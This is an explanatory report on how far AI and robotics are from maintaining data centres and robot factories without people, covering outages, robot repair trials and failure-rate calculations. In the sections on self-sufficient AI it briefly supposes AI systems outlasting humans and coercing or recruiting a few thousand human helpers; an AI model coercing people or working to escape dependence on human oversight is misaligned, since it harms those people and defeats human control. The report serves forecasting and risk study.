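# How far AI and robotics are from maintaining data centres and robot factories without people

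## What self-maintenance means and how to measure the distance to it

A data centre is a building full of networked computers, with the electrical and cooling plant that keeps them running. AI systems run in these buildings, and people maintain them. Technicians swap failed parts, engineers test and repair the plant, and contractors bring fuel and spares. Factories that build robots similarly depend on human labour. Some companies are trying to hand parts of this work to software-controlled robots, mainly to make repairs faster and cheaper. People who study the risks of AI are also interested in whether machines could do this work, because an AI system that needs human maintenance could not outlast humans. How far machines are from doing the work alone depends on which tasks one counts and how one measures the gap.

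### A data centre with nobody in it

Suppose that everyone leaves a large data centre tonight and nobody comes back, while the grid keeps supplying power. The first night without staff would have very little effect. Some computers fail every day in a building of that size, but operators install spare capacity to cover for them. According to a group at Microsoft Research, Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, the wait for a physical repair is usually days even with technicians present, and hours in urgent cases.

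Microsoft has come close to running this experiment for much longer. In spring 2018 its Project Natick team sank a sealed steel vessel, filled with dry nitrogen and holding 864 servers, off the Orkney Islands and left it on the seabed for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into components both helped. Nobody repaired the few servers that failed, and the plan for such a site was to replace all the servers about once every five years. So an operator of ordinary cloud servers can go years without repairs by tolerating some dead machines. This works less well for AI because, as Hong and colleagues point out, one failed network link or memory module can take a significant fraction of a cluster of AI chips offline, and a spare for every link would require too much money and energy.

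A data centre without staff gets into trouble when power or cooling fails. At 06:53 on 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the only grid feed then serving a Google data centre in London; staff had opened the breaker on the other feed for repairs. Batteries carried the load for about five minutes, which should have been long enough for the diesel generators to take over, but the generators never started. The controller had measured the voltage on the wrong side of the open breaker, where the supply was still live, so it sent no start signal (Google Cloud, 2026). The backup controller ran the same logic. Staff tried to move the load through the controller, but it blocked them because of the same reading, so they switched the site to a standby feed that could only be connected manually. Power returned to the halls at 08:20, and most customers' work was running by early afternoon.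 Without staff, the halls would presumably have had no power at least until the utility repaired its cable, which Google expected on 13 November.

Cooling can fail just as abruptly. In July 2026, the grid voltage at a Dutch site dipped for three milliseconds. According to Google Cloud (2026), which rents space there, a chiller controller went offline, the water pumps stopped and did not restart, and the backup cooling was already out of service because of building work. The hall reached 44°C about two hours later. People restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control, and restored power to a row of servers by resetting its breakers.

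Two hours is a long time by the standards of an AI hall. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) defines ride-through time as the worst-case interval between a loss of cooling and the interruption of computing. This interval is usually much shorter with direct liquid cooling, which carries heat straight off the chips and which operators are adopting for their most power-hungry racks. Diesel generators remain the usual standby, according to *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. If the generators start, they keep the site running a little longer, but someone has to bring more diesel when the stored fuel runs out. The institute added a minimum of 12 hours of stored fuel to its standard, as Mission Critical reported.

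So the empty data centre runs almost normally until its automatic controls mishandle a power or cooling fault. Much of it can then stop within minutes or hours.

People also cause some of these faults. In November 2025 a data centre near Chicago that hosts the CME exchange went down for ten hours. The operator, CyrusOne, admitted that staff and contractors had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before a freeze (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). Carrier Management (2025) reported that the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, and that the site had not automated critical functions. A site without people would have avoided this human error, but it would still have needed a way to prepare the towers for the freeze.

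The London failure required recognising that a "healthy" reading and a dark hall could not both be right, working out the cause, and getting round the controller. An AI agent might do that much. An agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or the building's control software and checking the results as it goes. Turning a key or resetting a breaker takes either a motor fitted in advance or a robot. Many factory robots are arms bolted to the floor; others travel on wheels or rails. A humanoid has legs, arms and hands, so it can in principle use the doors, ladders and tools that people use. Hong and colleagues prefer many small robots built for particular jobs, which they found cheaper than one large robot, easier to repair and better suited to working at height.

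### Three levels of self-maintenance

The weakest form of self-maintenance is *site upkeep*, in which machines do all the work on the site while people elsewhere still supply spare parts and power. Hong and colleagues' scale of data-centre automation runs from Level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to Level 4, where every repair happens without human supervision. Level 4 is close to site upkeep, but upkeep also includes testing generators, taking in fuel and preparing for winter. In 2024 they were still working on the lower and middle levels and thought a whole data centre at Level 4 was many years away. Microsoft says it wants its robots to do a broader range of work, from assembling racks to decommissioning them.

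Site upkeep depends heavily on that outside supply. If people vanished everywhere, not just from the data centre, electricity and water would quickly stop flowing, as Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* notes. Even with perfect robots, the data centre would then run only for about as long as its on-site fuel lasted.

In *upkeep with own parts*, the machines also make the site's spare parts from bought-in materials. A robot factory already makes some of the parts that robots contain, so we can ask what share of its needs it covers (its closure). A data centre makes no parts, and those it uses up include processors and optical transceivers, so it would need a chip factory alongside it to reach this level.

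*Self-sufficient AI* is the strongest form of self-maintenance. The term comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra imagines every human dying at once. AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems and the chips, robots, factories and power stations that support them could then keep copying themselves indefinitely. To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace the power supply and the buildings. Growth might come at first from more efficient code, which fits more copies on the same chips. Once those savings ran out, Cotra argues, the machines would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and put up new buildings and power plants. Over longer spans, they would also need new science to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against events such as geomagnetic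 storms.

This definition covers what machines actually do as well as what they could do. An AI system might be capable of running power stations through robots while people still ran them, but if those people died, it might not build the robots in time. Cotra accepts this dependence on deployment because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can, with regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years. A reader who doubts that will reject her forecast even while agreeing with her about ability. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots for years, doubts it. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra gives better-than-even odds of self-maintenance within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years. One of his reasons is a four-mile-an-hour delivery robot made by Starship, which seemed to work perfectly well when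 he first saw it. Six years later the company had grown a great deal, but its robots were still not everywhere.

### What happens when the people go

The levels define how much of the work machines must cover, but not how well they must do it. Cotra has a separate set of terms for that, which she explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, using farming as an example. If farmers had to give up tractors, weeders and combine harvesters, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. But if the farmers disappeared and the machines stayed, output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive. A sector can therefore be highly mechanised and still be no closer to running without people.

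Cotra defines *adequacy* as the point when machines could first produce something without people, however badly. *Parity* comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. *Supremacy* comes when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person who teams up with a strong program can at best defer to it on every move.

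For AI production, by which she means the entire chain of chips, chip factories, their equipment and power plants, adequacy is a lower bar than self-sufficiency. An automated chain that made a few chips a year would be adequate, but it would not be self-sufficient if old chips wore out faster than that, because the AI population would shrink. Adequacy also has to be measured over a stated period, because the deserted data centre delivers nearly full output on its first night but may deliver none after a year. The point at which machines become adequate is hard to observe, since no firm would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it. It is easier to observe in a data centre than in most places, because an operator can lock the doors of one hall and wait, which is roughly what the Natick team did.

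Cotra proposes measuring the distance to self-maintenance by how many people a given population of AI systems still needs. She guesses that the number today is tens of millions. It can fall gradually as automation spreads, and specialists can be counted separately from people who only follow instructions. Cotra and Lee discuss an AI population that survives with the help of a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces so that the AI can direct them. Lee expects AI to be able to direct people like this a decade or more before robots can replace them, but he thinks a thousand is far too few because the remaining jobs are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra cares about the number because a few hundred or a few thousand helpers are few enough for an AI system to coerce or recruit.

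### Counting doublings

A head count of this kind is only a guess so far, but we have years of data on other quantities. Many come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems with each other and over time. For hardware, a common measure is the mean time between failures, which is the total hours of operation divided by the number of failures. If ten machines run for 450 hours each and have 100 breakdowns in total, their mean time between failures is 45 hours.

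Where such a quantity grows by a constant factor, the distance to a goal is easy to work out. The gap between the present level and the required one is the *headroom*, and one can count it in doublings:

doublings left = log₂(required level ÷ present level)

time left = doublings left × doubling time

A hypothetical machine has a mean time between failures of 45 hours, and this figure doubles every eight months. Its owner wants a mean of 30 days, or 720 hours. That is 16 times the current figure, or four doublings, which take 32 months. Counting from December 2026, the machine would reach the target in August 2029.

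Suppose the owner instead wants a 90% chance that the machine will run for any particular 30 days without a breakdown. If breakdowns happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of running for a time *t* without one is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time between failures. A machine with a mean of 720 hours has only a 37% chance of getting through the 30 days. For a 90% chance, the mean must be about 7,200 hours, ten times as long. This stricter requirement adds log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, which take 27 months and move the date to late 2031.

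Raising the requirement tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, whatever the starting point. Those doublings take 13 months if the quantity doubles every four months, and more than six and a half years if it doubles every two years. Vagueness about the goal therefore affects the forecast less when progress is fast. An error in the doubling time scales the whole forecast. If each doubling takes twelve months instead of eight, the original 32 months become 48.

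The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, and often nobody knows the required level. Cotra would like someone to map every step in the chain behind AI and record what people do at each one. The required level can also fall. Natick's designers removed the need for repairs inside the vessel, and Hong and colleagues expect that a fully automated data centre could drop the layout that human technicians need. Lee suggests that people could fit the world's machines with bigger knobs for robots with clumsy hands.

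Trends can also change. Cotra asked whether one should extrapolate if production of capable robots doubled every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. Lee agreed for volume and cost, but worried about reliability. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is of little use however many the factory can make, and he sees no comparable trend for such faults. Ten years ago, he recalled, the self-driving car company Waymo could handle 99% of situations, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. In the terms used here, that improvement is a hundredfold cut in errors, or 6.6 halvings.

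A robot also needs several abilities at once, so the date depends on whichever arrives last. If software can plan a repair in two years' time, robot hands can carry it out in five and the robot can stay in working order in nine, the answer is nine years, not the average of the three. Cotra and Lee disagree about which ability will be last: Cotra suspects the robots' "brains", while Lee suspects their hands, energy use and durability. The rule is too strict when one strength can make up for a weakness, as many cheap, sturdy robots might make up for poor hands. It is too lenient when nobody has measured progress in a necessary ability. For example, Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take decades because so much of the know-how is unwritten,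 and no benchmark measures that know-how.

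## The repair work in a data centre and the robots tried on it

A data centre has small faults every day, mostly in the computers and the cables between them, and rare power and cooling faults that can stop a whole hall. Software can already do part of the work on both kinds of fault if the equipment has the necessary sensors and motors.

| System | Work that needs hands | Steps that software can do alone |
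|---|---|---|
| Servers and AI chips | Swap a failed chip, memory module, drive or power supply | Detect the fault, restart the machine, move its work elsewhere |
| Cables and optical transceivers | Reseat, clean or replace the transceiver; lay new fibre | Notice lost data, reroute traffic, test the link after the repair |
| Liquid cooling | Fix leaks, change pumps and filters, treat the coolant | Adjust flow and temperature, close motorised valves |
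| Power equipment | Replace batteries and breakers, reset or switch by hand | Transfer load between feeds, slow down the computing |
| Backup generators | Change oil, filters and starter batteries; take in fuel | Start test runs, record the results, order fuel |
| Building and security | Repair roofs, doors and pipes; clear snow | Monitor cameras, control locks, alert the guards |

### Fixing a bad link

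Many of the robot trials concern network links. A long link is usually a glass-fibre cable with an optical transceiver at each end, a small plug-in device that turns electrical signals into light and back. According to Hong and colleagues, when a link fails or keeps dropping data, Microsoft's technicians first reseat the transceiver, which means pulling it out of its socket, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the device and can improve the electrical contact, and it fixes the link surprisingly often.

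If the link soon fails again, a technician takes the cable off the transceiver, inspects both and cleans them. A link that carries 800 gigabits per second has eight fibres in one cable, and each needs its own inspection. If cleaning doesn't help either, the technician replaces the transceiver and then, if the link still fails, the cable. Replacing the cable usually means laying new fibre in the trunks beside and above the racks. The last resort is to replace the network card or the switch, the box that connects many links.

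Software detects the fault and opens a ticket that gives its location. The repair steps mostly follow a fixed order, so a robot rarely has to work out what to do next. Reaching the right transceiver is much harder, because a single rack can hold hundreds of cables.

Some faults also come and go. A speck of dirt may interrupt the light only at certain temperatures or when something vibrates, so a link can need several visits. These visits cause new faults, because a technician who pushes cables aside can disturb the links they carry. Hong and colleagues call these cascading failures. They suggest that a robot could report which cables it was about to touch, so that the network could move traffic off them first. Operators do little preventive work today because it takes technicians' time and risks new faults, but Hong and colleagues expect robots to make it practical. If several transceivers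 on a switch had needed reseating, a robot could reseat the rest at a quiet hour.

### How many repairs a day

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report on training a family of language models, contains the best-known count of faults in an AI cluster. Over 54 days, a training run on 16,384 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about 8 times a day. The run spread one calculation across all the chips, so a fault in one could halt the rest. Meta attributed about 78% of the stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Problems with the GPUs and their memory made up 59% of all stops, and network switches and cables made up 8%.

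Software handled nearly all the restarts, and only three stops needed significant manual intervention. But restarting the run on other machines leaves the faulty one unrepaired.

If every chip is equally likely to fail on any given day, the number of stops grows in proportion to the number of chips. For a run on 100,000 GPUs:

419 ÷ 54 × (100,000 ÷ 16,384) ≈ 47 stops a day

At Meta's proportions, about 37 of these would be hardware faults. Restarting the machine would clear some of them. If it cleared half, 18 or 19 a day would need repair by hand. But the count omits faults that never stopped the run, such as a dead link with a spare beside it, and newer chips may fail more or less often. Roughly 20 to 40 hands-on repairs a day seems a reasonable working figure for a site of this size, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

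A model of a data centre in orbit gives a similar number. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates about 70 interventions per megawatt each year for parts that fail at random or reach the end of their lives. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs like Meta's, which draws roughly 150 megawatts, would need about 29 interventions a day. The two numbers agree partly by luck, because the orbital estimate uses assumed failure rates and includes equipment that a site on the ground doesn't have.

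This work does not take many people. If each repair takes two hours, which is a guess, 37 repairs a day fill about nine eight-hour shifts. Staffing those shifts seven days a week takes about 13 people, or one for every 11 or 12 megawatts. A real site needs more, since these 13 do not look after the chillers, the generators or the building. Even so, wages are probably a small part of the cost of running the cluster. The main benefit Hong and colleagues expect from robots is faster repairs, which they think could take minutes instead of hours or days.

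Replacing old hardware may be a bigger job than fixing faults. In the orbital model, upgrades add 323 to 349 operations per megawatt each year, nearly five times as many as failures do. With packaging and consumables, a first-generation system would need about 6.6 tonnes of supplies per megawatt each year, or about a ninth of its own mass. An unattended site on the ground could keep its old machines for as long as they worked, but it would still have to handle failures. Even the orbital design, in which robots do the routine servicing, includes technical personnel at gigawatt scale.

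### Robots that handle cables

Microsoft Research has published one of the few measured success rates for a data-centre repair, in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding* by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues. Their robot, which reseats transceivers, has a gripper and two cameras on a motorised frame in front of the switch.

The robot photographs the pull tab of the target transceiver from two angles, and software marks five points on the tab and calculates their positions in space. It then builds a three-dimensional map of the nearby cables. A full map takes a few minutes and photographs from more than 50 positions, but a rougher local one takes seconds. Next, the software plans a path that lets the gripper push cables aside, but not ram one head-on or lift it. Ordinary planning software would find no way through because it avoids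 every object. The gripper has to stop within a millimetre of its goal with only the target's cable above it, or it would close on a neighbour's cable as well.

The planner succeeded in 92.6% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 30 trials on the real machine, each with a different arrangement of cables, the robot reseated the transceiver 25 times (83.3%). With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%. The robot generally did not harm the neighbouring cables. Most failures were at the edges of the switch, where ties pull the cables into a tight bundle. The setup also made the task easier, because the switch had a single row of cables with some free space between them and the robot had a 3D model of the switch in advance. The robot could only handle pull tabs that were the right way up.

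If robots succeeded on 83.3% of repairs, and so failed on one in six, a site with 37 repairs a day would need a person about six times a day. A second attempt would raise the success rate to 97% if failures were random, but a port that is hard to reach the first time will usually be just as hard to reach the second time. To need a person only once a month, the robots could fail on only one repair in 1,110. That failure rate is 185 times lower than one in six, which means halving it about 7.5 times. A single experiment doesn't show how long each halving would take, so it can't be used to predict a date. The calculation also favours the robots, because it assumes that all 37 repairs are as easy as reseating a transceiver.

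In the next step of the repair, Microsoft's cleaning robot takes the cable off the transceiver, photographs both ends, cleans whatever is dirty and reconnects them. Hong and colleagues found that it could inspect eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person. The whole job took a few minutes, including unplugging and replugging by the reseating robot. When the robot could not get a part clean enough, it called for a person. The team was not working on laying new fibre.

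Microsoft has since moved on to denser cabling. Its *CRAFT* page, which describes the work of its data-centre robotics team, presents a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from an Nvidia GB200, a recent AI system. The robot finds the port partly by touch, by sensing the forces as the plug meets the socket. *Chopstick-Inspired Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Datacenter Automation*, by Khurana, Hogg and colleagues, describes a tool for crowded racks that slides between cables and parts them without gripping any. One arm holds the gap open while a second inserts the transceiver. According to Microsoft, the two arms completed the whole sequence on real hardware, and the connector robot had a "high success rate". Without a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the newer robots' failure rate is closer to one in six or one in a thousand.

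The chipmaker Analog Devices has tried a more general method on a similar job. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team started with conventional software, which located a connector with cameras and then calculated each movement. The software worked, but it was sensitive to lighting and needed a lot of reprogramming even for a similar connector with a different number of contacts. So the team switched to imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through a task and a neural network learns to reproduce their movements. About 100 demonstrations of each phase were enough.

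The robot had to unplug a cable, press its end against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. He et al. tested six combinations of sensors and software 48 times each. The best, which used one camera on the wrist and another overlooking the scene, had a combined success rate of 76% for grasping and reinserting the plug. With the wrist camera alone, the rate was 36%, so a second camera evidently helps a great deal, and it is cheap to add. But every other port on the test board was empty, because the two-finger gripper could not have worked among closely packed plugs. The robot therefore achieved the 76% without the clutter that is the main difficulty in a real rack.

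Microsoft's planner can handle some clutter but needs detailed knowledge of the equipment. The Analog Devices robot needs only demonstrations, but it has not been tried in clutter. Hong and colleagues named the variety of components and the density of cabling as their two largest problems. A large cloud provider uses tens of transceiver designs. Their electrical ends are standardised, but the ends that people grasp vary in shape, colour, material and stiffness.

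### Meta's trials in working data centres

Laboratory trials leave out doors, flat batteries and equipment that customers are using. Meta has tested robots in working data centres, and WIRED described the tests in August 2026 after interviewing current and former Meta workers. The longest-running test is at Altoona, Iowa. Meta has been testing two Watney Robotics robots, each with two arms, on cabling work there since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). More than a year later, the robots were still slower than technicians and still worked under supervision.

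Meta is testing a Kinova arm for switching servers off and on. At its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, it is also testing ABB machines for reseating components. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* mentions an arm on a scissor lift that does this kind of work in Ohio. The simplest device is a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a Mac mini. It shows that much can be done without a general-purpose robot when the job is always in the same place.

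The robots spend time recharging, and cables on the floor get in their way. The technology site tbreak notes that people also have to open doors for them and guide them between buildings. Many of the obstacles, like these, have little to do with delicate handling. An operator could remove most of them with automatic doors, tidier floors and more chargers. The cabling may take longer to solve. TechRepublic reports that Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. This is consistent with Microsoft's demonstration on a GB200 switch, which showed that the movements needed to replace the connectors on one switch are possible. Meta was judging whether its robots could cable entire systems in a working hall.

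The most widely repeated figure from the trials is one Meta worker's estimate that a cable-swapping robot, if it worked, could take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. TechRadar turned this into a warning that robots could replace 80% of technicians, which is a much stronger claim. Meta has not confirmed the estimate or announced a timetable for wider use. Even if the worker is right, the rest of the workload would still require a person on site.

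Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry had "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". Meta says it needs more workers, and it has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year, so it does not seem to be planning for data centres without people.

The trials may nevertheless be changing what technicians do. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) quotes a worker who believes that Meta no longer wants people who can solve complex problems, only "smart hands" who can follow an AI system's instructions. This is one employee's complaint, but it fits Lee's expectation that AI will direct unskilled people well before robots replace them. Such a site would have automated most of the diagnosis but would depend on people for the physical work as much as before.

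### Needing fewer repairs

A site can also get closer to running unattended by needing less repair. The simplest method is to install more machines than necessary and leave the dead ones where they are. If every machine has the same chance of failing in any year, the number still working after *t* years is

N(*t*) = N₀ × e^(−λ*t*)

where N₀ is the number at the start and λ is the failure rate per machine per year. Meta's Llama 3 figures imply about 0.135 hardware faults per GPU per year. If half of them are permanent, λ is about 0.07, and the site takes ten years to lose half its GPUs.

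A fault in one GPU can make others unusable because GPUs share servers and racks. A typical server of the Llama 3 generation holds eight GPUs, and Nvidia's GB300 racks link 72. In the table, the failure rate is constant and only the number of GPUs that go offline together changes.

| GPUs lost with each failure | Failures per unit per year | Time to lose 10% of capacity | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
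| 1 | 0.07 | 18 months | 10 years |
| 8 (a server) | 0.56 | 10 weeks | 15 months |
| 72 (a rack) | 5.04 | 8 days | 7 weeks |

If the true failure rate is twice as high, all these times halve. But the size of the unit matters far more than the exact rate. The worst case is also avoidable if the software can work around dead chips. Suppose a rack has 72 GPUs but needs only 64. Its first failure comes after 72 days on average, but the ninth, which stops the rack, comes after about 23 months. The eight spares therefore keep it running for more than a year and a half longer. An unattended site would need spares that could take over the work of any failed chip, and software that could move the work to them. It would not need a spare for every link or memory module, which Hong and colleagues rightly say would cost too much.

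These calculations cover only the chips and assume that the building keeps supplying power and cooling. One fault in a pump or a transfer switch can shut down every rack at once, however many spares they have. If a site has such a fault once every two years on average, and only a person can fix it, the chance of getting through one year without a fault is 61%, and the chance of getting through five is 8%. An AI hall without repairs could therefore keep a useful share of its chips for a year or more, but would quite likely lose power or cooling before the chips wore out. An operator who wanted the longest unattended run would probably do better to buy a second set of pumps than more GPUs.

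Sealing the servers in should also make them fail less often. Microsoft's sealed Natick vessel had one-eighth the failure rate of servers on land. If ordinary servers on land fail at 3% a year, 86% would still work after five years without repairs. At the Natick rate, 98% would, so the vessel's designers could plan to make no repairs between replacements.

Some of that advantage might carry over to AI hardware. If only robots worked in a hall, an operator could fill it with nitrogen too, since nobody would need to breathe there. But Natick tested only ordinary cloud servers, and a GPU that fails because of heat or a manufacturing defect would presumably fail in nitrogen too. Sealing the hall would also make it harder for people to enter when the robots can't make a repair.

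A third method is to redesign the rack to make repairs easy for a robot. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank presented a server rack without cables. When a robot slides a server into place, the connections for power, data and coolant line up and join by themselves, so the robot only has to push or pull the server. SoftBank planned to use the rack at a data centre in Hokkaido and wants robots to run such sites eventually. The design avoids most of the difficulties that Microsoft and Meta have run into. However, it does not help in existing halls, and the optical connectors have to survive many more insertions than connectors made for occasional use by people.

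Other designs need different robots. Submer, a Spanish company, cools servers by immersing them in tanks of liquid and has developed a robot that lifts them out from above. It would not work with SoftBank's rack, where the server slides out at the front. Operators replace AI hardware often, so a different rack design could spread through new halls within several years. But the industry would have to settle on a standard first, or each hall would need robots designed for its own racks.

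### What robots do already, and what is left

The robots that operators use routinely mostly move things or look at them. Meta has self-driving tugs that haul heavy racks at sites in Iowa and Virginia. TechRadar reported in 2023 that Meta was also trying motorised carts for moving fully equipped racks, which one person could not move alone. Meta uses wheeled robots to track inventory and is testing them for inspecting failures. Their greyscale cameras cannot tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still have to do some of the checks.

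Inspection robots are further along at other data centres. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) describes a robot with a lift that raised an ordinary camera and a thermal camera as high as 2.4 metres in a working data centre with 140 racks. Four-legged robots patrol some sites, film around the clock and alert guards to intruders. Fortune (2026) reported that a director at Boston Dynamics, which sells such robots, described a "huge, huge uptick in interest" from data centres in a year. She has a commercial reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because the robots can easily carry a camera around a site.

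Robotic patch panels, which are sold commercially, move fibres from one connection to another inside a cabinet. Nokia Bell Labs has demonstrated a mobile robot that does something similar. Hong and colleagues point out that the panels are for rearranging the network. Fixing a broken transceiver is a separate job, and robots do it slowly or only in trials. The same is true of reseating, cleaning, swapping cables and switching servers off and on.

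The trials at Meta, Microsoft and Analog Devices did not cover most of the faults that could stop a whole site. None included repairing a coolant leak, changing a pump, replacing a high-voltage breaker or servicing a diesel generator. They also did not include laying new fibre or replacing GPUs, even though GPUs caused most of the stops in Meta's training run. An eight-GPU server can weigh well over 100 kilograms, and in newer systems the robot also has to disconnect the coolant. The ABB machines' reseating work is probably the closest any of these trials has come to replacing a GPU.

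One advantage in automating power and cooling work is that much of it involves large parts in fixed places, where a motor can often do the job instead of a robot. But motors do not help when the part itself breaks, and these repairs are too varied and infrequent to give a robot much practice. A robot at a large site might reseat thousands of transceivers a year but change a main pump only once, so learning from demonstrations, as the Analog Devices robot did, suits transceiver work much better than pump replacement.

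Robots also bring motors, batteries, cameras and grippers that can break, and somebody has to maintain them. Hong and colleagues want to avoid turning data-centre technicians into robot technicians. At a site that nobody can enter, the robots would have to repair one another as well.

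## What a robot factory needs in order to run and repair itself

Robots that repair one another will use up motors, gearboxes and cables, and the replacements have to be manufactured. A robot factory involves a much wider range of work than a data centre. Its workers and machines shape metal and plastic, wind motors, solder circuit boards, thread cables through narrow limbs, and test whether the finished robot can walk.

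### Making a humanoid

Figure, a Californian company, builds humanoid robots at a factory called BotQ. It cut many parts of its second robot, a prototype, from solid metal on CNC machines, which are machine tools that follow a computer program. Some parts took over a week to machine. According to *BotQ*, Figure's 2025 account of the factory, the company redesigned the third robot for casting, stamping and injection moulding, which can make such a part in under 20 seconds. These processes use complex steel moulds that wear, so a factory that maintains itself must also be able to repair and replace its moulds.

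Each powered joint contains an actuator, which combines a motor with a gearbox and usually some sensors. By April 2026 Figure had made over 350 robots and over 9,000 actuators of more than ten kinds, or roughly 26 actuators per robot. The company assembles actuators, hands, battery packs and whole robots itself, but buys many of the individual parts from suppliers.

The division of labour between people and machines varies from factory to factory, but it typically looks like this:

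| Step | What machines can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Machining and moulding | Cut or mould parts, load and measure them | Set up new parts, repair moulds and fixtures |
| Motor winding | Wind copper wire round the core | Finish awkward wire ends, clear jams |
| Gearboxes | Cut and grind gears, apply grease | Judge fit, play and noise |
| Electronics | Place and solder components, photograph the boards | Repair faulty boards, change over the line |
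| Wiring | Cut wires and attach their ends | Route cables through joints, plug them in |
| Final assembly | Carry modules, drive screws | Fit hands, cables and soft covers |
| Calibration | Move joints, measure errors, store corrections | Investigate odd readings |
| Testing | Run exercises, record the results | Trace faults, take robots apart, fix them |

Machines do best with stiff parts that a fixture holds in the same place every time. Figure automated the greasing of gearboxes early because a dispensing tool controls the amount and position of the grease better than a person with a grease gun. It also uses a robot to scan, test and load battery cells far faster than a person can. A cable is harder because it bends as soon as the gripper touches it, so the robot has to keep checking where it is. Microsoft and Meta had the same problem in their server racks. Changeovers, mould repairs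 and fault-finding are also difficult, because the job is seldom the same twice.

Testing shows how much of this irregular work is left. Each new Figure robot goes through more than 80 functional tests, as well as sessions of squats, shoulder presses and jogging that repeat the movements thousands of times. In April 2026 just over 80% of the robots passed at the first attempt, which left almost one in five needing someone to work out what was wrong. This can happen even when robots rarely fail any individual test. If there were exactly 80 tests and failures were independent, the average pass rate per test would be about 99.7%.

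Figure had reached a rate of one robot an hour. If it kept that up day and night, it would make 720 robots a month, and about 140 of them would fail. To have only one failure a month, it would have to halve the failure rate about seven times. Figure reported that the pass rate was improving weekly, so it is probably higher by now. But an unattended factory could simply set the failed robots aside and ship the rest. Losing a fifth of its output would be tolerable. A broken moulding machine is much more serious, because without it the factory may not be able to finish any robots.

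### Factories with nobody on the floor

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, has the best-known lights-out factory, one that runs for some period with nobody on the production floor. An encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, gives the usual figures: Fanuc has operated this way since 2001, its robots build about 50 robots every 24 hours, and they can run unsupervised for as long as 30 days. *Direct input and output system*, which draws on an interview with Tetsuro Mori, who created the factory's material-handling system, also describes 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing. Mori's system is as essential to these runs as the robots are, because the machines stop when they run out of metal.

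On its page about its factories, FANUC claims only "long hours of continuous unmanned machining". The page also lists plants that assemble robots and motors, but the claim is about machining. The trade magazine Industrial Automation India reports that several Fanuc production lines can run by themselves for weeks, including weekends and holidays. Long unattended machining runs therefore seem well established, but the evidence for a month of unattended robot assembly is second-hand.

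Freitas and Zachary (1981), a paper on factories that copy themselves, reported that Fanuc planned to open a robot plant near Lake Yamanaka with 100 supervisory staff. The number would grow to 200 within five years, less than a tenth of the staff in an ordinary machine factory with the same output. A Japanese government study in the 1970s had aimed for a crew of 10 in place of about 750 workers.

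The 30 days are also a maximum. Before such a run, people can fill the stores and fit new tools, and afterwards they can repair whatever has stopped. Postponing human work for up to a month is very useful to Fanuc, but maintaining a site without people would require machines to do that work too.

Lights-out production has not spread to most kinds of manufacturing. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing cases are in high-volume work with little variety, such as a machining cell that makes one part for weeks. Such a cell can run unattended overnight with robot loaders, automatic measurement and sensors for tool wear, but a change in the product mix or one fixture that drifts out of position can stop it. Firms that make short runs of many different parts rarely earn back the cost of the extra equipment.

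Maintenance is the other limit. In principle, software can predict a failure from sensor data and order a repair before the machine stops. Singh reports that most predictive maintenance projects are still pilots or cover a single use, and that many only feed a dashboard. Those projects still need someone on site to read the dashboard and act on it.

### Robots on robot production lines

Several companies now advertise robots that build robots. Fanuc's robots have done this for decades, so the main novelty is that the robots being built are humanoids, as are some of the robots building them.

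Agile Robots, in Munich, appears to have gone furthest in automating assembly. In *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots*, Koetsier (2026) describes production lines where robots assemble other robots, including the company's humanoid, while people do the trickiest parts, such as the hands and the final assembly. The article is a journalist's account rather than a press release, and it closely matches the table above. Koetsier does not report how long the lines run without people.

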